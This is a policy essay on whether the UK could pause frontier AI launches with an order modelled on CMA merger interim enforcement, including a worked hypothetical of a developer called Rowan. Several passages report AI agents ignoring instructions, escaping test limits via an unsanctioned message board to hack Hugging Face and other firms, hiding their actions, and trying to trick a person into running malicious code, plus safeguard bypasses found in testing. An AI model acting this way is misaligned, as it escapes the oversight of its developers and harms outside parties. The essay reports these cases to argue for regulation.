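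They do so voluntarily. The institute's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), says the institute is not a regulator and is not responsible for release decisions. In a description of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself "a secondary check". It did not have the capacity to evaluate every model, so it chose those likely to be riskiest, based partly on the computing power used to train them and how accessible they would be. It also said it does not aim to certify any system as safe, because the science of testing is too young.

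Those documents are more than two years old, but the legal position has not changed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed in November 2026 that AISI is still not a regulator. The committee added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if AISI and the company disagree about the model's safety.

In practice, the AI Security Institute (AISI) can test a model if the developer hands it over, suggest fixes, warn ministers and publish what it finds. In September 2026, for instance, it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But AISI cannot demand a model, make a developer wait for the results or block a release.

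AISI tested both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch. In a June exchange in the Lords, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that AISI had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards, including some that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had done the tests but did not comment on the alleged findings, and said that sector regulators were best placed to manage the risks.

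The exchange does not show whether Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses before it launched the model. If it had, the voluntary system worked, but AISI had no legal power to delay the launch if Anthropic had not fixed them.

### Promises and proposals for a UK law

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" for the companies developing the most powerful models, and it made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. It has not introduced a bill to do this. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used them by October, according to Rough.

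The government has generally held that AI should be regulated "at the point of use", with a medical regulator handling AI in medicine and a financial regulator handling AI in banking. This makes sense for most software, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and risky in another, but it works badly where the danger comes from the model being available at all.

In January 2026, the government was asked in a written question what it could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if AISI thought the model posed a serious risk of helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In his answer, published by Parallel Parliament, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to laws on chemical and biological incidents and to the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts. Excluding a developer in this way would not stop anyone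 else from using its model.

Critics say ministers have waited too long. In a Lords debate on 4 June, one speaker rejected two arguments they attributed to the government, that it is too soon to legislate and that regulation would come at the expense of innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker complained that waiting had produced only "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action". After the Hugging Face incident, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

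Two parliamentary committees then called for new law. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, proposed an AI bill and a single AI regulator with real enforcement powers (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mainly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. Parliament could meet most of those concerns without giving anyone the power to delay a launch.

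The business committee came closer in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November. It listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including no statutory right of access to models, no safety evidence before release, and no "powers to restrict or halt deployment". It treated irreversible releases as a separate gap that needs stronger safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had gone further in 2023 by proposing approval gates for advanced models, modelled on US medicines regulation. Approval gates would work like a suspensory merger regime, whereas a power to halt deployment would be closer to UK merger control.

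Either kind of law would raise an awkward question about what to test. As eWeek pointed out, a testing requirement could cover only the underlying model, or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. The agent may be able to do much more damage.

The government has not chosen between these approaches. In October it was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He will use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Under it, independent experts could check how developers manage risks, and developers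 would have to report incidents quickly.

Burnham offered the companies AISI's help with evaluating models and asked them to be transparent. He did not announce an AI bill, and Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that he wanted international principles to come first. The same day, AISI published a letter at his request saying that current safety methods had "significant limitations". AISI had no reliable proof that these methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

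### UK powers that exist for other reasons

Some UK regulators can already order a company to stop offering a product, which could be an AI model. Three of their powers are most relevant.

| Power | What the regulator needs | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures, section 35 of the Competition Act 1998 | The CMA is investigating a suspected breach of competition law, and considers it necessary to act urgently to prevent significant damage to a person or group, or to protect the public interest | Businesses under investigation |
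| Interim enforcement order, section 32 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | The CMA has reasonable grounds to suspect that a company has broken a conduct requirement, and considers an order necessary to prevent significant damage, to stop conduct that could make its later action less effective, or to protect the public interest | Companies with strategic market status |
| Enforcement notice, section 149 of the Data Protection Act 2018 | The data protection regulator is satisfied that an organisation has broken, or is breaking, data protection law | Organisations that handle personal data |

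Despite its name, the second instrument has nothing to do with the merger IEO.

Suppose a company that dominates office software builds a new AI assistant into its word processor and blocks every rival assistant. The CMA could investigate this as an abuse of dominance. If rivals were likely to suffer significant damage before the investigation ended, the CMA could use section 35 to make the company stop blocking them or hold back its own assistant.

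The CMA can act under section 35, even to protect the "public interest", only while it is investigating a suspected breach of competition law. A developer does not commit such a breach merely by selling a dangerous model, such as one that helps people write computer viruses. The digital markets power is limited in the same way because it depends on a conduct requirement, which is a rule the CMA has written for a particular company. The CMA's first designations, in October 2025, covered only Apple and Google. Google's designation in search included the AI-written summaries in its results but left out its Gemini assistant.

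Data protection law applies to more developers, because models are trained on text about real people and process whatever users type. The regulator can use separate notices to demand information and to inspect an organisation, but it needs an enforcement notice to make the organisation stop. In urgent cases it can require compliance within 24 hours, but it must first be satisfied that someone has broken the law, which is a much higher threshold than for an IEO.

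The UK regulator came close to using this power on an AI product in October 2023. It sent Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, a preliminary notice about My AI, a chatbot Snap had released to all its UK users that April. The regulator thought Snap had failed to assess the privacy risks properly, particularly for children. My AI stayed available while Snap produced a fuller assessment in response, and in May 2024 the regulator closed the case without issuing a final notice.

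### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there. The authority objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data, that the chatbot gave false information about people, and that nothing kept young children from using it. Users' data had also recently leaked.

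OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after explaining its use of data more fully, giving people a way to object to that use and adding an age check. The authority continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

The order led to changes in four weeks, while the dispute over the fine lasted more than a year after the authority imposed it. An emergency order can work even if the regulator's later penalty is not upheld, though OpenAI still lost a month of business in Italy. The authority acted four months after ChatGPT's launch, when millions of people were already using it. Its concerns were about personal data, so it could not have made the same order against a model whose only problem was that it could give users too much information about viruses.

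### Two powers of the European Commission

The European Commission has a power similar to section 35, but its test is harder to meet. The Commission must find, at first sight, that a company has broken EU competition law, and there must be an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition.

The Commission turned to this power after Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to exclude rival general-purpose AI assistants. The change took full effect in January 2026. In February the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures to keep rivals on WhatsApp while it investigated. That threat led Meta to offer in March to let them back for a year for a fee. However, the Commission was trying to keep AI products available rather than delay the release of one.

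The European Commission's other power is much closer to a launch pause. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and, where "necessary and appropriate", require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may first hold talks with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

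The Commission does not have to show a breach of competition or data protection law, and the fines are on a similar scale to those for breaking an IEO. But the Act does not require developers to get approval before launch, and it largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. An escape during internal testing, like the one that ended at Hugging Face, may therefore fall outside the Act.

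## What a CMA-style order would offer an AI regulator

No government has proposed an AI hold order, and nobody appears to have suggested merger control as a model for pausing an AI launch. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) lists fifty older mechanisms for checking or stopping a decision, from football referees to ship quarantine, but not merger control. The closest proposal may be *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (ARI, 2026), an American policy blueprint that would let the government intervene when an imminent threat outpaces existing safety standards, subject to prompt judicial review.

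Merger control is worth borrowing from because it has a detailed procedure for the period between the first suspicion and the final decision, which AI law mostly lacks. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system could restart.

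### Let the launch happen, but keep it reversible

At phase 1 the CMA usually lets a deal close. Alder can own Birch, but must keep it separate so that the CMA can still order Alder to sell it. An AI regulator that copied this would let a developer release its model to a limited group of customers, from servers the developer controls, provided the developer could cut off the customers' access. Banning the release entirely would be like forbidding the deal to close.

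Developers already release models in this way. Anthropic began Project Glasswing with roughly fifty organisations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that allows for restoring an earlier version of a model, reducing access or, as a last resort, taking the model off the market. The reviewers wanted the developer to say more precisely what would trigger a pause or withdrawal. Under a hold order, the regulator could decide when to take either step.

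This assumes that the developer still controls the model. The CMA forbids merging companies to close a deal in the unusual cases where closing would itself do the damage. Publishing a model's weights is similar, so a hold order would have to ban publication for as long as it lasted. Even a hosted model can help someone cause harm before the developer cuts them off, so the first customers would have to be few and known to the developer.

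Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 shows why the choice of limit matters. The company could not sort its users by nationality, but a list of approved business customers would probably have been easier to apply.

An order also cannot give a developer controls that it has not built. To test this point, Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm. Where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at each point where someone could halt it. Without a duty of this kind, a regulator could order a limited release and find that the developer could only release the system in full or not at all.

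### Acting on suspicion

To make an initial enforcement order, the CMA needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that a merger has happened or may happen. If Parliament copied that test, a regulator could freeze any model whose developer had announced a launch. The CMA avoids freezing every merger by choosing which ones to investigate. An AI law should probably narrow the test itself, by requiring reasonable grounds to suspect that a release might cause a serious harm on a statutory list, which UK law does not yet have.

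A "might" test would be as useful to an AI regulator as it is in merger law. According to Perez, the US government pointed in June to a demonstrated way round the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. A regulator with a "might" test could have limited the release without first settling that dispute.

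After pausing a launch, the regulator would still have to decide whether the model is harmful. A low threshold for a pause is tolerable only if the regulator can test the model and reach a decision, since otherwise a suspicion could keep a harmless product off the market indefinitely. A merger freeze that ends at phase 1 lasts roughly four months, which could be most of the time before a developer replaces a model. An AI hold order would therefore need an expiry date, which an IEO does not have.

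The CMA can act within days because it has a standard template. An AI regulator could draft its own in advance and ask developers which duties they could carry out at a few hours' notice, which would spare them a scramble like Anthropic's in June. The same month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. It complied under protest, and the arrangement was based on voluntary agreements. A formal order would at least have given OpenAI written duties, an end date and a decision it could appeal.

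A template saves time only if it fits most cases without much editing. The CMA's template covers the acquirer's whole business in case a remedy involves part of it. An AI regulator would seldom need such broad coverage for that reason, so its template could cover just one model and the versions derived from it. This narrower scope would avoid much of the trouble Facebook had.

### Leaving other launches alone

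The main alternative is to require developers to get permission before launching any advanced model. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues that this would add delay, cost and uncertainty in a market where development cycles often take months. It notes that US safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Aircraft are an extreme comparison, but any queue for approval would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

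Under a merger-style system, a developer whose launch raised no concerns would not have to file anything or delay the launch. The AI regulator would need its own version of the CMA's mergers intelligence staff, and their job would be harder. The CMA can learn from a press release that two competitors are merging, but an AI regulator is unlikely to learn from one that a new model can write a working computer virus. It would have to rely on AISI's tests, which are voluntary, and on outside researchers and developers' own employees. If the regulator heard nothing from these sources, the system would put little burden on developers because it was missing problems.

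The Center for Data Innovation also fears that politicians would use pre-approval to pressure developers. A case-by-case power would not remove that danger and might make it worse, because the regulator could choose whom to stop for bad reasons. Published reasons would help, as would a quick appeal, which both ARI and Rosenbacke and colleagues want. The appeal would have to be quicker than Facebook's case in the CAT, or an eight-week AI order would expire before the tribunal could rule on it.

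### A launch in ten days

Suppose a British developer, Rowan, announces on Monday 7 June that it will launch a hosted model on Thursday 17 June. On Tuesday 8 June, an outside tester tells the regulator that she got round the safeguards and made the model write working attacks on hospital software. Rowan says her test was unrealistic, and the regulator does not yet know who is right.

The dates below use the CMA's usual intervals for mergers.

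| Date | Step | CMA interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 9 June | The regulator sends Rowan a draft order and proposes a monitor | One working day to comment |
| Friday 11 June | The regulator makes the order and sends draft directions about the monitor | The order takes effect at once; one working day to comment on the directions |
| Tuesday 15 June | The regulator issues final directions | Two working days to nominate a monitor |
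| Thursday 17 June | Rowan launches to approved customers only and nominates a monitor | Three more working days to appoint one |
| Tuesday 22 June | Rowan appoints the monitor | |
| Friday 25 June | Rowan's chief executive signs the first compliance statement | Every two weeks |
| Friday 6 August | The order expires | 40 working days, the limit for phase 1 |

The order is in force six days before the launch, even though the regulator has given Rowan a chance to comment. But the monitor arrives five days after the launch. Until then, the regulator could check the list of users itself, or make Rowan wait for the monitor before letting any customers in.

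The main clauses might read as follows:

1. Rowan may provide the model only to the customers and testers on the attached list, and only from servers that Rowan controls. It must be able to end anyone's access within one hour.
2. Without the regulator's written consent, Rowan must not publish or transfer the model's weights, or do anything else that might make a later restriction less effective.
3. Rowan must keep its test results, its usage records and a working copy of each version of the model. It must tell the regulator immediately if it suspects a breach or learns of a new way round the safeguards.
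4. Rowan's chief executive must sign a compliance statement every two weeks. Rowan must give the monitor the access to staff and records that the monitor reasonably needs.
5. The regulator must answer urgent requests for consent within one working day and other requests within five. The order ends after 40 working days unless the regulator renews it and publishes its reasons.

Clause 2 adapts the general ban on pre-emptive action in the CMA's template, and clauses 3 and 4 adapt its reporting duties. Clause 5 departs from the CMA's practice, because the CMA sets itself no deadline for answering requests. The clause also has a weakness, since a regulator that was behind could keep renewing the order. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that only an independent body should be able to extend an emergency stop, which would be a sensible addition.

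### Three requests from Rowan

Rowan would ask for exceptions much as a merging company does. The CMA's *Template Derogation Letter* (2025) warns that the CMA can fine a business up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for supplying false or misleading information without a reasonable excuse. Requiring the company to supply the evidence suits AI well because the developer has the model, the usage records and the engineers who built the safeguards.

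On 10 June Rowan asks to let twelve named researchers at two outside firms test the model. The regulator agrees and adds them to the list when it makes the order the next day. Under the CMA's test, a step must normally be necessary before the final decision. This one is, because the regulator needs to know whether the original result was right. The conditions resemble the CMA's safeguards for confidential information. The researchers sign non-disclosure agreements, work only through Rowan's servers and keep their findings from anyone who does not need them. They also send their results to the regulator and Rowan at the same time, so Rowan cannot pass on only the reassuring ones.

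Rowan's second request is to move all 3,000 of its business customers from its old model to the new one on 17 June. It argues that their contracts promise the upgrade and that it could cut any of them off within an hour. The regulator refuses because the customers already have a working product and a criminal with a stolen password could do a lot of damage in an hour. The CMA is similarly reluctant to allow integration that a company promises to undo later.

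Rowan then says it plans to retire the old model on 30 June, which would leave the customers with nothing. The regulator tells Rowan to keep the old model running, much as the CMA expects an acquirer to try extending the seller's support for a target before providing that support itself. The regulator makes an exception for 20 suppliers of hospital software, who can use the new model to find and repair the weaknesses that the tester exploited. These suppliers are the new model's only customers at launch.

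Rowan's third request is to make security fixes without waiting for consent each time, since it expects to find ways of blocking the attack. Under the CMA's rule against retrospective consent, a fix that was ready on a Saturday could have to wait until Monday, leaving a known weakness open. The regulator therefore consents in advance to any change that only restricts what users can get from the model. The CMA does something similar when it approves a series of staff changes in one derogation. Rowan must report each fix the same day and keep the earlier version so that testers can compare the two.

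Before Rowan could admit more customers, AISI would test any fix for the regulator by trying to get round it. The American case followed roughly this course. Anthropic trained a classifier, a filter that recognises and blocks certain requests, to stop the method the government had complained about. Access then returned in stages and was fully restored 19 days after the order. At that pace, Rowan could open its model to everyone on 30 June, 13 days later than planned.

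That outcome depends on the regulator being able to understand technical evidence and answer quickly. If each of Rowan's requests had taken as long as a typical request in the Giphy case, the pause would have lasted much longer, however good Rowan's evidence was.

### Checking that Rowan complies

Rowan's chief executive would have to find out what the company was doing before signing the fortnightly statement, because signing a false one could be a crime, as in merger cases. The statement should also be easier to sign honestly than Facebook's was, because Rowan's computers record who has used the model, whereas Facebook had to track staff changes across a huge business. This advantage would disappear if the regulator added vague duties, such as a promise that the model was safe, which no chief executive could check.

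However, Rowan could admit thousands of extra users to its online service and remove them within the two weeks between statements. A monitor with direct access to the usage records would probably notice.

Under the CMA's system, Rowan would pay the monitor. Rosenbacke and colleagues object to this kind of arrangement and want AI developers to pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no developer pays the people who scrutinise it. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing the kind of decisions they discuss, but their concern is reasonable. There are only a few leading developers, and a monitoring firm that upset one might lose a large share of its future business. The CMA's controls over a trustee's appointment and pay reduce the risk, but a levy on developers would be a better protection and would require no other change to the order.

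The same paper also proposes giving the supervisor authority to stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. The CMA's trustees can only report to the CMA. Having the monitor report and the regulator decide would work for Rowan as long as the regulator could respond to an urgent report at any hour. If the regulator closed for the weekend, the monitor might need a short emergency power of its own.

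Finding monitors could be the harder problem, because they would need to understand advanced models and be independent of the companies that make them. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that people who can do this work often have worked, or will work, for an AI laboratory. They would still have those ties if someone else paid them for the monitoring.

Suppose Rowan loses patience and opens the model to everyone on Monday 28 June. A daily penalty would add up until Rowan closed access again, but it would have to exceed what Rowan was earning.

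The regulator would have to move fast for the daily penalty to work. Under the CMA's rules, the penalty doesn't cover days before the company receives a provisional penalty notice, and it normally stops growing on the day the company complies. If the regulator took a month to prepare the notice, Rowan could run the model for that month and owe only a fixed penalty. The monitor's records could supply the evidence for a notice within a day or two.

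The CMA can also ask a court for an injunction to enforce an order, and anyone who suffers loss because a company broke the order can sue. An injunction might be the regulator's most useful tool against a model that was gaining users by the hour, because people who defy one risk punishment for contempt of court. Rowan's directors would have good reason to obey if they and the company were within the court's reach.

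## Where a CMA-style order would fail for an AI launch

The order against Rowan looks workable partly because Rowan is a British company that keeps its model on its own servers, and because a tester raised the alarm nine days before the launch. Many real launches would lack at least one of these advantages.

Parliament could fix some of these weaknesses by requiring advance notice of new models, imposing an automatic hold before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable one, and setting a legal test with a deadline. But no statute can recall copies of a model or make a Chinese company obey a British regulator.

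### Published weights stay published

The CMA can make an order after a merger has closed because the target usually still exists. It froze Giphy 25 days after Facebook bought the company and could still order a sale. If a developer had published a model's weights 25 days earlier, an order to remove the download would leave users with the copies they already had. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can also get past a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning their copy (training it further).

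The regulator therefore has to act before publication, and it may not have long. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives the dates for Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot announced the model on Thursday 16 July 2026 and offered it as a hosted service immediately, but published the weights only on 27 July. At the CMA's usual pace, a regulator that sent a draft order on 17 July could have made the order on 21 July, six days before publication. But Moonshot chose to wait those eleven days, and a developer that publishes the weights on the day it announces a model would leave the regulator no time to make an order.

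An automatic hold would solve this for developers within the UK's reach. A developer wanting to publish the weights of a highly capable model would have to notify the regulator and then wait, perhaps for 20 working days. It could sell the model as a hosted service in the meantime, and the hold would lapse if the regulator did nothing. The notice should give separate dates for hosted access and for the weights, since these can differ, as they did for Kimi K3.

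This would be a small suspensory regime inside a voluntary one. Similarly, merger law already requires the most powerful digital firms to report certain purchases before closing them. The wait would be harder on a university group that has no hosted service to sell, so the threshold would have to be high enough to exclude ordinary research models.

A hold delays only people who have no good substitute for the model. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A hold on one of the world's best models might therefore gain some months before another developer published one as good. The hold gains no time if an equivalent model is already available to download, so the regulator should have to check for one before extending it.

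A few months can still be valuable if people use them to repair their software, as in Project Glasswing.

### The regulator may not know about the model

The CMA can usually learn of a merger from public sources, but outsiders may not know that an AI model exists until its developer announces it. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for some time. The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents can harm people outside the company without a launch.

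In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored their instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). In a July test, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. They got past the test's limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, according to the House of Commons letter to the AI minister. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also hacked three other companies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

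If Rowan's model had escaped from a test in May, the regulator could not have helped. Rowan did not announce the model until 7 June, and the order applied only to its release.

The European Commission has had trouble with the same gap. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into both companies. Lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered what had happened (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In early December, more than four months after the Hugging Face hack, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

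A UK law could avoid that argument by covering the use of a model as well as its release. Section 72 already lets the CMA act on a merger that is only "in contemplation", so there is a precedent for acting early. The law would need three additions to the merger model:

- Developers would notify the regulator before they started using a highly capable new model internally, especially as an agent with internet access.
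- They would report escapes and near misses within a day or so.
- The regulator could restrict internal use, for example by ordering a developer to disconnect its agents from the internet and keep their records.

The government has started to consider the second of these. On 12 October it said it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). A week later it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, detailed regulations would follow consultation with industry.

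These duties would still depend heavily on the developer, which can report only what it notices, and agents may hide what they have done, as OpenAI's did in July. The regulator would learn from a notice that a model exists, but not what it can do. Someone outside the company has to test the model to find that out. AISI tested agents from OpenAI and Anthropic and found unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*).

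Restricting internal use could also do a developer serious harm. On 30 November the Prime Minister read MPs part of a letter in which AISI said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). An order that stopped a developer from using its best model internally might therefore stop much of its research, whereas a delayed launch would hold up only one product.

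Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies. That would be like having a monitoring trustee in place before any order, and it could reveal things a developer would not volunteer. At the same session, the MP Liam Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

### What would end the pause

An IEO supports an inquiry that has a legal test, deadlines and remedies. An AI hold order would have none of these unless Parliament created them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

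In his proposed principles for AI legislation, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). That is a sensible reason to start a pause, but a law also has to specify what would end one. The UK's AI minister came closer to doing so in October, when he told developers not to release a system if they could not "adequately control the risks", but no UK law defines adequate control.

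Suppose Rowan has blocked the original attack by 6 August, when its order expires, but testers have found another that works once in every 50 attempts. The regulator has to decide whether the model is safe enough. If the legal test were that nobody can get round the safeguards, Rowan and its competitors would all fail it, and the pause would become a permanent ban. The *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time.

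A more useful test would depend on how much the release would add to what people can already do with other models, and how bad the resulting harm could be. Parliament could borrow some thresholds from developers' own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, which typically describe capabilities that would pose severe risks and conditions for halting deployment. But the companies wrote these policies for themselves and can change them. If the law held each developer only to its own policy, the most careless company would face the weakest rule, so the statute would need a common minimum.

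Parliament could not copy the merger standard of proof, though. In phase 2 the CMA has to find that harm is more likely than not. If the regulator thought there was a 5% chance that Rowan's model would let criminals shut down ten hospitals, Rowan would win easily under that standard, even though most people would want the regulator to win. The law would have to let the regulator act on a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, and say roughly how low for each kind of harm.

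The deadline is easier to draft. After 40 working days, the regulator could clear the model, clear it with conditions such as a filter or a restricted list of customers, or start a longer inquiry with its own time limit. If it did none of these, the order would lapse. The regulator would need the CMA's power to stop the clock when a company is late with information, because otherwise Rowan could delay its answers until the order lapsed.

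A well-drafted order could therefore guarantee that a pause ends, but AISI's tests might still not be reliable enough by then to give the right answer.

### Stopping the main sale

Alder and Birch can both keep selling software to dentists while an IEO keeps them apart, but Rowan's order lets it sell its new product only to 20 hospital suppliers. An eight-week hold could put a start-up with one product and six months of cash out of business.

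The courts might therefore defer less to an AI regulator than they did to the CMA in Facebook's case, where they never had to weigh the order's burden against its benefit. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Treasury order that had shut an Iranian bank out of the UK financial market over nuclear proliferation concerns. It did so partly because the Treasury had not let the bank comment first. A narrow majority also found it irrational and disproportionate to single out one bank for a risk that other banks posed too.

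An AI developer could make a similar argument, as Anthropic did about the American order when it pointed to comparable public models. A British regulator that paused one model but not comparable ones would need a good explanation.

The regulator would have a reasonable defence in Rowan's case. Rowan had a chance to comment on the draft, its 3,000 existing customers still have the old model, and the order has an end date. Judges are also likely to give weight to an expert body's view of a safety risk, especially in the first few days, when nobody has had time to test the model properly. They would have less reason to defer as evidence came in.

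The law could reflect this by making the regulator meet a higher standard each time it renews an order. The first order might require only reasonable suspicion. To renew it, the regulator would have to show a tribunal that the remaining restrictions were proportionate, and the tribunal would have to decide within days.

Parliament could also compensate developers when a suspicion turned out to be wrong. This would help the start-up, but it might make the regulator too timid, and nobody can reliably measure what a product would have earned if it had launched two months earlier. It seems better to spend the money on making decisions faster.

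Even with these changes, a launch hold would cost a developer more per week than an IEO usually costs an acquirer, so it is fair for the courts to scrutinise launch holds more closely than IEOs.

### Launching everywhere except Britain

The CMA's order affected Facebook's whole purchase of Giphy because Giphy was a single company, which Facebook could not buy everywhere except in the UK. But an AI developer facing a British hold order can block British users and launch in the rest of the world on the same day.

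The business committee's report says that American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction make the majority of the most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) says that Britain hosts no frontier laboratory, though this overlooks Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but has its headquarters in London. A British order could have real force against DeepMind but would have very little against the Chinese firm Moonshot.

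Developers do sometimes delay or withhold releases in Britain. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Developers released 7% of them later in the UK than in the United States, or not at all, compared with 11% in the EU. Regulation, mostly data protection law, appeared to be the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases it found. But people in the UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time.

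These figures suggest that developers want British customers and will usually put up with some regulation to get them. A regulator's behaviour also seems to matter, since the UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws and GovAI attributes the difference to tougher enforcement and slower guidance in the EU. But no UK regulator had the power to pause launches in those years, so we cannot tell from the figures how developers would respond to such a power.

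A hold that covers only Britain could stop a British hospital from handing its patient records to an unreliable agent, but it could not stop a criminal abroad from using the model to attack that hospital. A serious drawback is that it would also prevent the hospital's software suppliers from using the model to find weaknesses in their products before attackers do. In October 2026, researchers used OpenAI's tools to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites the discovery as a reason to worry about anything that delays British access.

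For launches by foreign developers, it may be more effective to regulate the customers. In August the government proposed letting ministers order companies in critical sectors, such as energy, water and health, to stop buying from a supplier or restrict their use of its products. Ministers adapted the idea from the rules that removed Huawei equipment from 5G networks (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). A British water company would have to obey such an order wherever the developer is. But ministers could keep the supplier's name secret and would not have to send the supplier a copy of the order, so a developer might find it hard to challenge. An AI hold order should not copy those provisions.

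The government went further in October with a new clause in the same Bill. As Smith describes it, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run tests, with sanctions if they refused. It could cover a developer because an energy company or data centre used its model. MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Bill was still going through Parliament a few days later (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026)). Even if the clause becomes law, it will not by itself enable the UK to enforce sanctions against a company with no staff or assets there.

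Other governments are best placed to remedy this weakness. California's proposed shutdown power, which Johnson reported in November, would cover OpenAI and Anthropic in their home state. If AISI found a serious problem, it could send the evidence to a Californian regulator that could stop the model everywhere. Parliament could authorise AISI to share the evidence but could not make California act on it.

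### Five per cent of an AI developer's revenue

The merger penalties are percentages of turnover, so they would rise with a developer's size. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, or about $186 million a day.

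| Penalty | Amount for Anthropic | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fixed penalty (5% of annual turnover) | $3.4 billion | 18 days |
| Maximum daily penalty (5% of daily turnover) | $9.3 million a day | 72 minutes of each day |
| Fixed penalty at the rate of Meta's £50.5 million fine (0.09%) | About $60 million | 8 hours |

Whether these sums would deter a developer depends on what it would gain by launching early. If a new model raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, the increase would be about $19 million a day, or just over $1 billion during an eight-week hold. Anthropic would earn back a fine at Meta's rate in a little over three days.

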